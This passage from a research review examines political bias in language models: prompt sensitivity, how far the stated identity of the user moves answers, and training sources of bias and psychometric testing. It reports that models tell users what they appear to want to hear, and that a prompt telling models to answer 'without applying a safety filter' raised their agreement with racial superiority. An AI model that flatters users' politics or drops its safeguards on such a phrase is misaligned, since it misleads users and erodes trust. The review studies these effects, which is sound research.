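The answers depend most on what the statement proposes, which moderately supports the claim that they express views. Resampling is the weakest of the tests, because repeating one prompt a hundred times measures the smallest source of variation and misses a larger one.

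The larger models contradicted themselves less often. Depending on the rewrite, between 3.5% and 27.0% of Gemma 3 4B's clear answers flipped to the wrong side, compared with 0% to 14.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. Negations and opposites still caused the most contradictions. But the larger models also answered closer to neutral, and the calculation leaves out unclear answers. Gemma 3 12B had a clear leaning in only slightly more than half of all cases. Some of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore come from the larger models giving fewer clear answers.

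Huang and colleagues also ran a model on the original statement, saved the intermediate values it computed, and copied some of them into its run on the reworded statement. Copying the output of a middle or late layer, just before the answer, often restored the original answer. They point out that this shows where the change in the answer can be undone, which may not be where it began.

When models vote on real parliamentary motions, their single answers are also less stable than their overall pattern. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), smaller models sometimes switched between for and against when the researchers rephrased the prompt, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. The models' overall ideological positions remained stable under every phrasing.

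Translation can have a larger effect on a model's stance. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly international disputes. They asked each question directly, with a short argument against the model's first answer, with an argument for each side, in reversed form, and in the languages of the countries involved. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

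That figure includes some easy questions, such as whether women should have the same rights as men. On contested questions, a brief counterargument could change a model's answer. GPT-5 first answered that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring, then answered that they had not after it was given a counterargument. When asked about seven disputes between countries with different languages, the models switched sides between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suggest that a prompt draws more on training text in its own language, but they did not test this directly.

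### Three hundred ways to give one test

In September 2026, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues returned to the Political Compass Test in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, giving it to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. They sampled 300 combinations of language, framing, instructions, answer labels, option order and other details, and averaged the results. The test's scoring formula is secret, so they reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the official website.

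The reconstruction showed that a program that always picked the first option would land 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, regardless of the propositions' content. Many earlier studies presented the options in one fixed order, so they couldn't rule this out. Debevc and colleagues reversed the options, the labels, or both, so that any such effect averages out to zero.

With that correction, the larger models still came out left-libertarian. The researchers also counted how many individual answers pointed in that direction, where chance would give 50%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 50% on both axes, so its position near the centre reflected no political leaning. Gemma 3 27B scored 71% on the economic axis and 70% on the social one. The tendency is real and grows with model size in both families, but about three in ten of Gemma 3 27B's answers still point the other way.

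Other choices changed the score without removing the lean. Switching among the 14 languages shifted it by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, far less than the reversals over the Aegean. The two results are compatible because the Political Compass covers general principles, while Greek and Turkish texts contain opposing positions on the islands.

One framing, which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much larger effect. Under this framing, all 12 model variants shifted towards the authoritarian end when they answered in free text, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Agreement with the proposition about racial superiority rose by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. A libertarian score therefore depends partly on the model's tendency to reject premises, which a single sentence can weaken.

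The study also explains why a low temperature can make a model look steadier than it is. As the temperature fell, the models' answers to any one prompt became more certain, but small changes to the prompt affected the answers more. The uncertainty now came from the wording rather than the sampling, so a researcher using a single prompt would miss it.

Debevc and colleagues also let the models write an answer in English before choosing an option. In ordinary chat, scores moved by −0.65 on the economic axis and −0.72 on the social one, which could be chance. In the Qwen models' reasoning mode, where they first work through the question at length, scores moved by −1.91 and −1.54. Only 12 prompts per model matched closely enough for this comparison. Still, GPT-3.5 and Mistral moved the opposite way on the economic axis when they answered in free text, so an open format doesn't push models in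 one predictable direction.

### Slant in the prompt

Open formats have their own problem, because someone has to write the requests. IssueBench, the 2025 study of writing assistance, inserted issues into templates taken from real conversations. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (August 2026) compared such templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in imitation of real users. Both sets covered six topics and included requests for information and opinions as well as help with writing. GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 responded to the prompts, and three other models rated each response on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral.

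GPT 5.4 mini's responses to neutral requests for information on climate change averaged −1.63 with templates, close to the urgent climate action end of the scale, and −0.39 with prompts written by Claude. Chalkidis attributes the stronger leaning to the phrase inserted into the templates, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that a response is needed. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task with a neutral user, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 without.

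If this is right, some of what looks like a model's opinion on climate change is its response to a leading question. But climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of the difference, and the two methods agreed almost exactly on artificial intelligence. Prompts that Claude wrote to sound even-handed might also invite balanced replies and hide a leaning that a loaded template would exaggerate, so it isn't obvious that either number is the model's "own" position.

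Researchers can at least measure how much difference wording makes and compare it with the effect they care about. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models legal scenarios about international conflicts and swapped which country was the aggressor. A judge model scored the differences between each pair of answers from 0 to 15. As a control, they also reworded the opening sentence without swapping the countries. Rewording alone produced substantial differences, which would have looked like bias without the control, and swapping the countries added another 1.24 points.

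### Who seems to be asking

None of these experiments specify who is asking the questions. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether models make their own assumptions about that person. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test, a shorter Pew quiz and the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Without any information about the user, all six models leaned left on all three. On the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, 70% to 77% of the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'.

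The researchers then put one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. On the Political Compass, five of the six models crossed to the right of centre. GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from −2 to 2, while GPT-4o stayed left of centre, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. The same sentence with "a progressive Democrat" raised the share of answers closer to Democrats to between 85% and 93%. The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the distance between the answer distributions.

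Törnberg and Schimmel think the models treat the ordinary test prompt as coming from someone who leans left. When they asked the models to describe the likely user, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear on the 30 most divisive questions. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when they had no information about the user, 87% when the user was a progressive and 19% when the user was a conservative. On this account, a political test partly measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

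Random variation can't explain the asymmetry, which appeared in every model when the researchers repeated the main comparison four times at a temperature of 1 and once with greedy decoding.

A more serious objection is that the models may read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas ideologically committed models should have resisted. This reply is weak because there are only six models, and if all of them followed the instruction and ended up in roughly the same place, those that started furthest left would automatically have moved the most. A better argument comes from two other versions of the prompt, in which the user was a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. These are much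 harder to mistake for instructions, and they produced a smaller version of the same asymmetry.

It is also unclear how much the left lean depends on the models responding as if the user were an academic. When the researchers described the user as a student with civics homework, an ordinary American or a retiree, the answers hardly changed. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean under ordinary test conditions is real and reject only the idea that those conditions are neutral.

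Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, found similar behaviour in free text. They asked 13 models for short commentaries on invented news events, and varied whether the prompt included the user's political identity, the user's opinion, or both. Some models responded more to the identity and others more to the opinion. The two together generally moved the answers less than the sum of their separate effects. Fu, Meng and colleagues conclude that a model's political stance is not a fixed trait.

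That conclusion needs some care because their prompt told the model that it was writing for a user "whose background is provided below", which is nearly an instruction to adapt. The shift towards the user's party was small in the Princeton audit of ordinary ChatGPT accounts, where the model had only its memory of past conversations. People also adjust what they say to the person asking, and survey researchers have studied this for decades without concluding that respondents have no opinions. But the change seen with their prompt, from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones after a single sentence, would be unusually large for a person.

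The studies differ on which users a model gives way to. In the multiple-choice tests, models gave way mainly to conservatives. In Chalkidis's experiment, GPT 5.4 mini mostly adapted to users on the side it already favoured. With the prompts Claude had written, GPT 5.4 mini's answers to requests for information on immigration averaged −0.02 for neutral users and −0.04 for users who wanted to restrict immigration, but −0.78 for users who favoured it, a clear move towards their side. Grok 4.3 behaved similarly.

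The starting points probably explain the disagreement. When forced to choose, the models began so far to the left that a progressive user could hardly move them further. In free text, GPT 5.4 mini began near neutral on immigration and could have moved equally far either way, but it moved in only one direction. This one-way movement is better evidence of a leaning in the model than a left-wing score on a questionnaire, although it comes from two models and a handful of topics. It also suggests that a model can look neutral under a neutral prompt and still have a leaning that appears only when users take sides.

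## The reading of bias as a technical limitation

On the defect reading, a leaning that survives rewording, reordering and translation comes from how developers build models, and a model built differently would lean less or not at all. Some supporters of this reading blame the training text, which contains more writing from some groups than from others. Others blame the objective of predicting text, which could produce biased models even if the text represented everybody fairly. Still others blame post-training, in which the judgements of relatively few people shape the answers that millions receive. A leaning can have all of these causes at once, but each needs its own evidence.

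### Unrepresentative training text

Pre-training rewards accurate prediction, so a model tends to reproduce the balance of opinion in its training text. Suppose three quarters of the documents about raising the minimum wage describe benefits and a quarter describe costs. The model that predicts these documents best will complete a neutral sentence on the subject with a benefit about three times as often as with a cost. Post-training starts from those probabilities, so an assistant can inherit the imbalance even if nobody intended it.

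Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by changing the training text. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning documents from news sites and the discussion forum Reddit, making six sets of similar size, and filtered out hateful posts. They then further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on one set at a time and gave each resulting version the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of writing replies, so they had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose".

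Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the test's 20-point social axis, but most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points on that axis, and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more documents didn't push it to the extremes.

The researchers then trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy on hate speech differed little between versions, but their errors affected different groups. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, they scored 86.2 and 86.9 respectively.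 Left-leaning versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with CNN and the *New York Times*, and right-leaning versions did the opposite. These gaps are mostly small, but they show that a leaning acquired from ordinary, non-hateful text can affect a task that doesn't involve stating opinions.

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with better controls on a larger model, Llama 2 13B. They further trained copies of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news matched by topic and date, or a random sample of Chinese web pages. Every copy then went through the same post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers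 in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable than the original's almost 80% of the time. All three sets made answers somewhat more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect, so extra Chinese text alone can't explain the result. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

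Such text is common in real training data. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, share long passages with state-scripted or state-curated articles. These documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions, the proportion reached 24%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. However, Llama 2 was trained on relatively little Chinese, so 6,400 articles probably changed it more than they would change a model trained on plenty of other Chinese text.

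These experiments show that training text can give a model a political leaning. It is harder to establish whether text caused the left lean of ordinary chatbots, because their developers keep the training text secret. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects the choice of text, the supported languages and the moderation rules together, so it is difficult for outsiders to separate their effects.

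In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three models whose training text is public. They used other language models to sort about 1.4 million English documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. They also measured how far the documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules, and compared these positions with the models' answers to the European voter-guide statements that Ceron had used in 2024.

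| Training text | Stage and model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pre-training, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Example answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
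| Preference pairs | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier misclassified left-leaning documents as neutral more often than right-leaning ones. The OLMo 3 base model already had the same pattern of stances as the post-trained model, although base models give weaker and less consistent answers. This makes it less likely that post-training alone creates the leaning.

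The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each rests on only eight points, one per policy. The pre-training datasets are also so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably match a dataset it was never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues accept that their result doesn't establish a cause. But together with the two training experiments, it makes the training text a very plausible source of at least the direction of the models' lean.

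### The prediction objective

If unrepresentative text were the whole problem, a more representative collection would solve it. Resnik argues that it wouldn't, at least for harmful biases such as racial and gender stereotypes. The argument runs as follows:

1. A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and developers train it to match the distribution of human writing as closely as they can.
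2. A model that matches human writing this well will also capture much of what lies behind it. That includes grammar and knowledge of the physical world, but also people's prejudices.
3. The distribution of words doesn't separate what a word means from what merely happens to be common, or what is acceptable to infer from what isn't.
4. Later training can't reliably remove the unacceptable patterns, because it has to preserve most of what the model learned.
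5. Harmful bias therefore follows from the design of these models.

Resnik illustrates the third step with nurses. Nurses are healthcare workers by definition. They are likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true at present and is harmless to use as a clue. They are also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, since most nurses are women. But it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics support it. In training text, all three facts appear as words that often occur near "nurse", and the objective rewards a model for using any of them.

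Resnik's most technical reason for the fourth step concerns the usual method of training on human ratings. This method includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because without it the model can drift into gibberish that happens to earn high ratings. Developers therefore can't strongly suppress the harmful patterns without risking the useful ones. They also can't see clearly what they have changed. Resnik cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training models to write malicious computer code also led them to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, including a suggestion to hire a hitman to deal with a husband.

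The paper also offers a formal definition of bias, which doesn't assume that bias is bad:

B = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o))

Here P(o | a) is the distribution of outputs o for a particular input a, P(o) is the distribution when the input is ignored, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If the input doesn't affect the output, D is zero and the bias is infinite. GPT's recommendations in the 2026 midterms would score high on this measure, since it named the Democrat almost regardless of the race.

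Harmful bias is then the part of a decision that depends on information the system shouldn't use, such as a person's gender. Resnik's formula compares the outputs with and without that information, but it again takes the inverse of the divergence, so as printed it gives infinite harmful bias to a system that ignores gender completely. The divergence itself fits the verbal definition. The slip doesn't affect the main argument, which doesn't use the formula.

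One objection is that models may learn these distinctions from text. Resnik concedes that the paper does not prove otherwise, but places the burden of proof on those who think models do learn them. Resnik thinks asking a model is not enough, because its explicit answers can differ from its other behaviour. Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans positively when asked directly, yet still showed prejudice against speakers of African American dialect.

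This reply doesn't quite meet the objection. People write sentences in which nurses are women, but they also write that it is sexist to assume so, and they rarely write anything similar about blue uniforms. If a model can learn people's prejudices from text, as the second step assumes, it should also be able to learn their disapproval of those prejudices. The third step therefore seems too strong if it means that text contains no evidence of the difference. A weaker version still holds, which is that even a model that represents the distinction will use the gender statistic whenever that improves its predictions, because nothing in the pre-training objective discourages this. The dialect findings support this version, since those models could evidently produce the approved answer.

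Resnik also limits the claim to models trained on huge, largely unselected collections of human text, and accepts that the conclusion could change if developers trained them differently. The argument explains why a model would pick up the political opinions in its training text, but not why it would lean left instead of right. A lean in either direction would also require an imbalance in the text or in later training.

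### Post-training on particular judgements

Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers. In preference optimization, they show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Often a separate network, called a reward model, first learns to predict the preferences. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is modelled as

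P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developers then train the language model to earn a high reward after subtracting the penalty Resnik describes. The penalty is the model's divergence from the model they started with, multiplied by β, which sets the penalty's strength.

A small majority among raters can become near certainty in this way. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer in favour of immigration to an otherwise equal answer against it. The reward model learns a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the language model originally gave the two answers equal probability, ideal training would multiply the odds of the favourable answer by e^(0.41/β). With β = 1, the model gives that answer 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1, it does so about 98% of the time. Real training doesn't match this ideal exactly, but the calculation shows how training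 on divided opinions can produce a model that almost always gives the same answer, as with text-davinci-003 on the Pew survey questions.

If the raters are unrepresentative, the process amplifies the views of the wrong people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies this as a source of bias. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then tuned seven models separately on the ratings of liberals or conservatives, women or men, and white or Black participants.

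Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings gave answers about 3.5 points less toxic than those tuned on men's. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24 points compared with an untuned model, while using only the majority verdict cut it by 16. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, so part of the difference between groups could arise because its scoring is closer to one group's standards than another's. The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects a model's tone, but it didn't measure political positions, so it doesn't show that this choice produces a left lean.

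Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how models' positions change during training. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and repeatedly tested them with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, and it came early. When they trained the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. When they used Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

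Preference optimization usually changed models' stances much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to take the same political position. Raters choose the clearer or more helpful answer, so there is no political difference to amplify. There were exceptions, and one method raised support on climate change by 0.27 even with a standard dataset. When Bhatia and colleagues built artificial pairs whose positions did differ, the same methods could change the model's stance considerably. If these results hold for commercial models, the example answers are a more likely source of political bias than the raters. Some of those answers come from other models. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat makes models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides.

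### Training for truth

Political bias might also arise without any bias among raters, because developers want truthful models and truthfulness itself might favour one side. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first examined three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave higher scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics. The researchers then trained new reward models, based on three sizes of Pythia, only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, covering scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts, and removed the little political content they found.

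They tested the reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the models still scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was usually larger for larger models. Writing style might have been responsible, for example because false statements and conservative ones both contain more negations. To check this, they trained a simple program that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the pattern on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets.

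The results by topic don't fit very well with the interpretation that left-leaning statements are more often true. The truth-trained models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions and the right most strongly on the death penalty, and both are largely disputes about values. On climate change, where the scientific evidence is clearest, they favoured the left by close to the average amount.

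Another possibility is that the models had already learned from their pre-training text to associate factual writing with left-leaning views. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of any pre-training dataset that Ceron and colleagues examined. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) makes this more plausible by showing that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favour different values even when trained on the same preference data. The result could also come from the political statements used in the 2024 study, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have written better ones for the left. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

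### Do better models lean less?

Calling a leaning a "limitation" suggests that it should shrink as models grow, just as larger models make fewer grammatical mistakes and get more facts right. In *Large Means Left*, a study set in Germany, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found that the leaning instead grew with model size.

They used the Wahl-O-Mat, an online voter guide from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. The version for the February 2025 election has 38 statements on topics such as a motorway speed limit and military support for Ukraine. Seven open models answered "yes", "neutral" or "no" to each statement, once in German and once in English. Each answer was compared with a party's answer and scored 1 if they matched, 0 if they were opposite, and 0.5 if only one of the two was neutral. The average score is the model's agreement with that party.

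To get one number per model, the researchers divided an imaginary parliament among five parties in proportion to the model's agreement with each. They placed the parties at equal distances from −1 to 1 in the order in which they sit: the Left, the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Christian Democrats and the far-right AfD. The average position of the seats is the model's score. All seven models came out left of centre:

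| Size of model | Models tested | Average distance left of centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 9% |
| 32 billion | DeepSeek R1 32B, s1 32B | 14% |
| 70 billion | Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B | 22% |

Language had a smaller effect, with averages of 13.5% in German and 15.0% in English. The Llama 3 models scored about 3 points further left than the Llama 2 models of similar size. DeepSeek R1, the only Chinese model, was in the middle of the group.

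The sample has only seven models, and one of them distorts the comparison. Mistral answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements, which guarantees about 50% agreement with every party and a score near the centre. Without Mistral, the average for the small models, calculated from the published agreement figures, is about 12% instead of 9%, which narrows the gap to the largest models but does not close it. The clearest comparison is between the two Llama 3 models in English, because neither gave any neutral answers. The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with the Left on 63% of the statements and with the AfD on 38%, while the 70-billion version agreed with the Left on 79% and with the AfD on 25%.

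The comparison with real voters is less reliable. Exler and colleagues place the elected parliament 37% to the right of centre, but their formula gives about 21% for the seats won in 2025 (64 for the Left, 120 for the Social Democrats, 85 for the Greens, 208 for the Christian Democrats and 152 for the AfD). Even the corrected figure isn't comparable with the models' scores, because a voter picks one party, while the formula divides each model's seats among all five parties.

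Debevc and colleagues also found an increase with model size on the Political Compass, in both Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Waight and colleagues found that the difference between Chinese and English in how favourably models answer questions about China grows with size too. This may be partly because small models answer inconsistently, and inconsistent answers average out near the centre. In that case, the leaning would already be present in smaller models but hidden by noise.

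This counts against the idea that a leaning is a mistake that more capable models will stop making, but it is much less of a problem for the other versions of the defect reading. A better model of skewed text will reproduce the skew more faithfully, and a model that gets better at the wrong objective won't get better at anything the objective leaves out. In both cases the limitation lies in what developers train the model to do, and greater ability can make it worse. But a model's size doesn't determine whether it leans. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the *Washington Post* test suggest that developers can train a very capable model to present both sides.

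### A defect by which standard?

A leaning counts as a defect only if the model fails to meet some standard. Several standards apply to a political answer, and the same answer can meet one and fail another.

An answer that presents only arguments against the death penalty is faulty by some standards but not by others. If models should reflect public opinion, it is faulty in the United States, where a majority has long supported the death penalty, but not in a country where most people oppose it. If models should be neutral, it is faulty in both. If they should be accurate, it is acceptable as long as its claims about deterrence, wrongful convictions and the like are true, because facts alone can't settle whether the state should execute anybody. If they should treat people equally, one answer isn't enough to judge, and somebody would also have to ask for the case in favour and check whether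 the model argues it equally well.

Even people who agree that a model should represent everybody can hold it to incompatible standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes three. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective a user requests, or give each answer as often as the population would. Suppose 60% of a country supports a policy. A model that argues only for the policy in 60% of conversations and only against it in the rest meets the last standard without presenting both sides in any conversation.

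Accuracy and neutrality conflict when parties disagree about facts. If one party rejects a well-established finding, an accurate model will sound closer to the other, and moving its answers to the midpoint would introduce an error. Nobody knows how much of the truth-trained reward models' leaning comes from accuracy of this kind, so removing the leaning could correct a bias or create one.

Sometimes a government sets the standard for how a model should behave. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between biases that models inherit from society and restrictions imposed by law. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a model that leaves out such information is working as the regulator intends, even though the omission is a serious defect by a standard of accuracy or completeness.

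Reading bias as a defect is most convincing where people largely agree on the standard. Few would defend a detector that, whatever its politics, catches hate speech against one ethnic group better than against another, and the partisan versions of RoBERTa differed in this way. People agree much less about taxes or migration, so Ceron and colleagues write about a model's "stances" and avoid the word "bias", which many readers take to mean something that needs correcting. They ask developers to document what the training text contains rather than include equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text. They think complete neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion the same opportunity would include apologies for Nazism.

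## The reading of bias as a psychological characteristic

On the trait reading, a language model's political answers come from more general dispositions. A person who supports open borders, generous welfare and same-sex marriage might do so because they care strongly about equality, and a psychologist can measure how much they care with a questionnaire that mentions none of those policies. If models have such dispositions, measuring a few of them could explain many answers and predict answers to new questions. Researchers first studied personality and values in models, and later politics.

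### GPT-3 fills in a questionnaire

In *Who is GPT-3?* (2022), Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg asked what kind of person GPT-3 would be. They gave its DaVinci version two questionnaires. The HEXACO inventory uses 60 items to measure honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. On the Human Values Scale, respondents rate how similar they are to each of 21 briefly described people, such as someone who wants to be rich, and their answers are used to score ten values from 1 to 6. The researchers sent each item in a separate prompt, at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and collected 100 answers per item at every temperature above 0.

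GPT-3's average personality scores were similar to those of human samples, ranging from 3.05 (emotionality) to 3.75 (honesty-humility) on a five-point scale. Its value scores were more unusual because it scored above the human average on all ten values, including both tradition and stimulation, which few people value highly at the same time.

The researchers then repeated the values questionnaire with a "response memory", so each prompt also included the earlier items and GPT-3's answers to them. The average for conformity fell from 4.51 to 2.17 and for security from 5.87 to 2.69, while universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and self-direction stayed above 5. These results look much more like a person's values, which is why Miotto and colleagues recommend the method. But the trait reading is hard to reconcile with scores that can halve when earlier answers become visible. A program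 that predicts text will also tend to continue a half-finished questionnaire as if one person were filling it in, so the coherence may come from the text in the prompt.

Miotto and colleagues treat the small spread of answers at each temperature as possible evidence of a consistent personality, although repeating one prompt is the weakest test of stability. They also warn that GPT-3's training data may have included the questionnaires and research on them. They conclude that GPT-3 contains "traces of a personality profile".

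Other early researchers measured the personality expressed in a model's text. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that a model's answers reflect the personality traits of its training data, and examines GPT-2, GPT-3 and two other models. Pellert and colleagues based a research programme, which they called AI psychometrics, on a similar idea.

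### AI psychometrics

Pellert and colleagues didn't ask their models to write anything. They used zero-shot classification, in which a model sorts text into categories without seeing any examples of the task. Their version relies on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another:

1. The researchers pair an item, such as a statement about being talkative, with one of the inventory's responses, such as "agree strongly".
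2. The model returns the probability that the item entails the response.
3. Doing this for every response gives a distribution over the whole scale.
4. The inventory's usual scoring rules combine the items into a score for each trait.

This procedure involves no random sampling, so it gives the same result every time. Pellert and colleagues left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT partly because these models' answers can vary between runs. They also couldn't run these models on their own computers, so they couldn't be sure which version they were testing. They included BART, which combines elements of GPT and BERT, an older Google model, but most of the other models they tested follow BERT's design. The clearest early statement of the trait reading therefore contains no direct evidence about the GPT family.

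| Inventory | What it measures | Main result for the English models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big Five Inventory | Five broad personality traits | High agreeableness and extraversion, low neuroticism |
| Short Dark Tetrad | Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism | Mostly between 2 and 3 out of 5, but high narcissism in DistilRoBERTa and BART |
| Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire | Ten basic values | Low scores on most values, but high achievement in DeBERTa |
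| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Moral concerns, including authority, loyalty and purity | More weight on these three concerns than politically moderate Americans give them |
| Gender/Sex Diversity Beliefs Scale | Beliefs about gender and sex | Emphasis on similarity within each sex, little affirmation of gender diversity |

The values questionnaire has one version with male pronouns and one with female pronouns. DeBERTa scored noticeably higher on achievement with the male version, which Pellert and colleagues count as a sign of gender bias. A psychological inventory has thus detected the kind of bias that the defect reading addresses.

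The results for morality and gender look conservative, whereas most chatbots lean left. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa also scored on the authoritarian side of the Political Compass before any partisan training. Two quite different instruments therefore gave similar results for closely related models, none of which had been post-trained as assistants. This is modest evidence that the inventories detect something the models learned from text.

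It is less clear what an entailment score measures. "Nonbinary gender identities are valid" doesn't entail either "agree" or "disagree", and the "I" in a questionnaire item need not refer to the model. A high score could mean only that the two phrases fit well together in the training text. Pellert and colleagues point out that the probabilities generally had one peak rather than favouring both ends of the scale, even though nobody had told the models how the responses were ordered. This pattern rules out an obvious kind of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the answers describe the model.

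### From training text to a profile

The reasoning behind AI psychometrics has five steps:

1. Human writing contains the attitudes, values and personalities of its authors.
2. A model trained on this writing absorbs them.
3. Each model ends up with a lasting profile of its own.
4. The profile affects what the model writes in other tasks.
5. Inventories can therefore reveal the profile.

Few psychologists would dispute that people's writing reflects their personalities. The Big Five model grew out of the idea that people have coined words for the most important differences between them. The training experiments with RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2 showed that models learn political attitudes from text, but they learn them from a great many people. A model trained on both conservative and progressive writing may learn to continue either kind without acquiring a single outlook somewhere in between.

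The evidence that each model has its own profile is mixed. Pellert and colleagues found the six English models' Big Five profiles "surprisingly homogeneous". In their review, Ye and colleagues report noteworthy personality differences between models, but they also cite research suggesting that separately trained models converge on similar behaviour. Psychologists use traits mainly to describe how people differ, so if every model is equally agreeable, agreeableness can't explain why one model answers differently from another.

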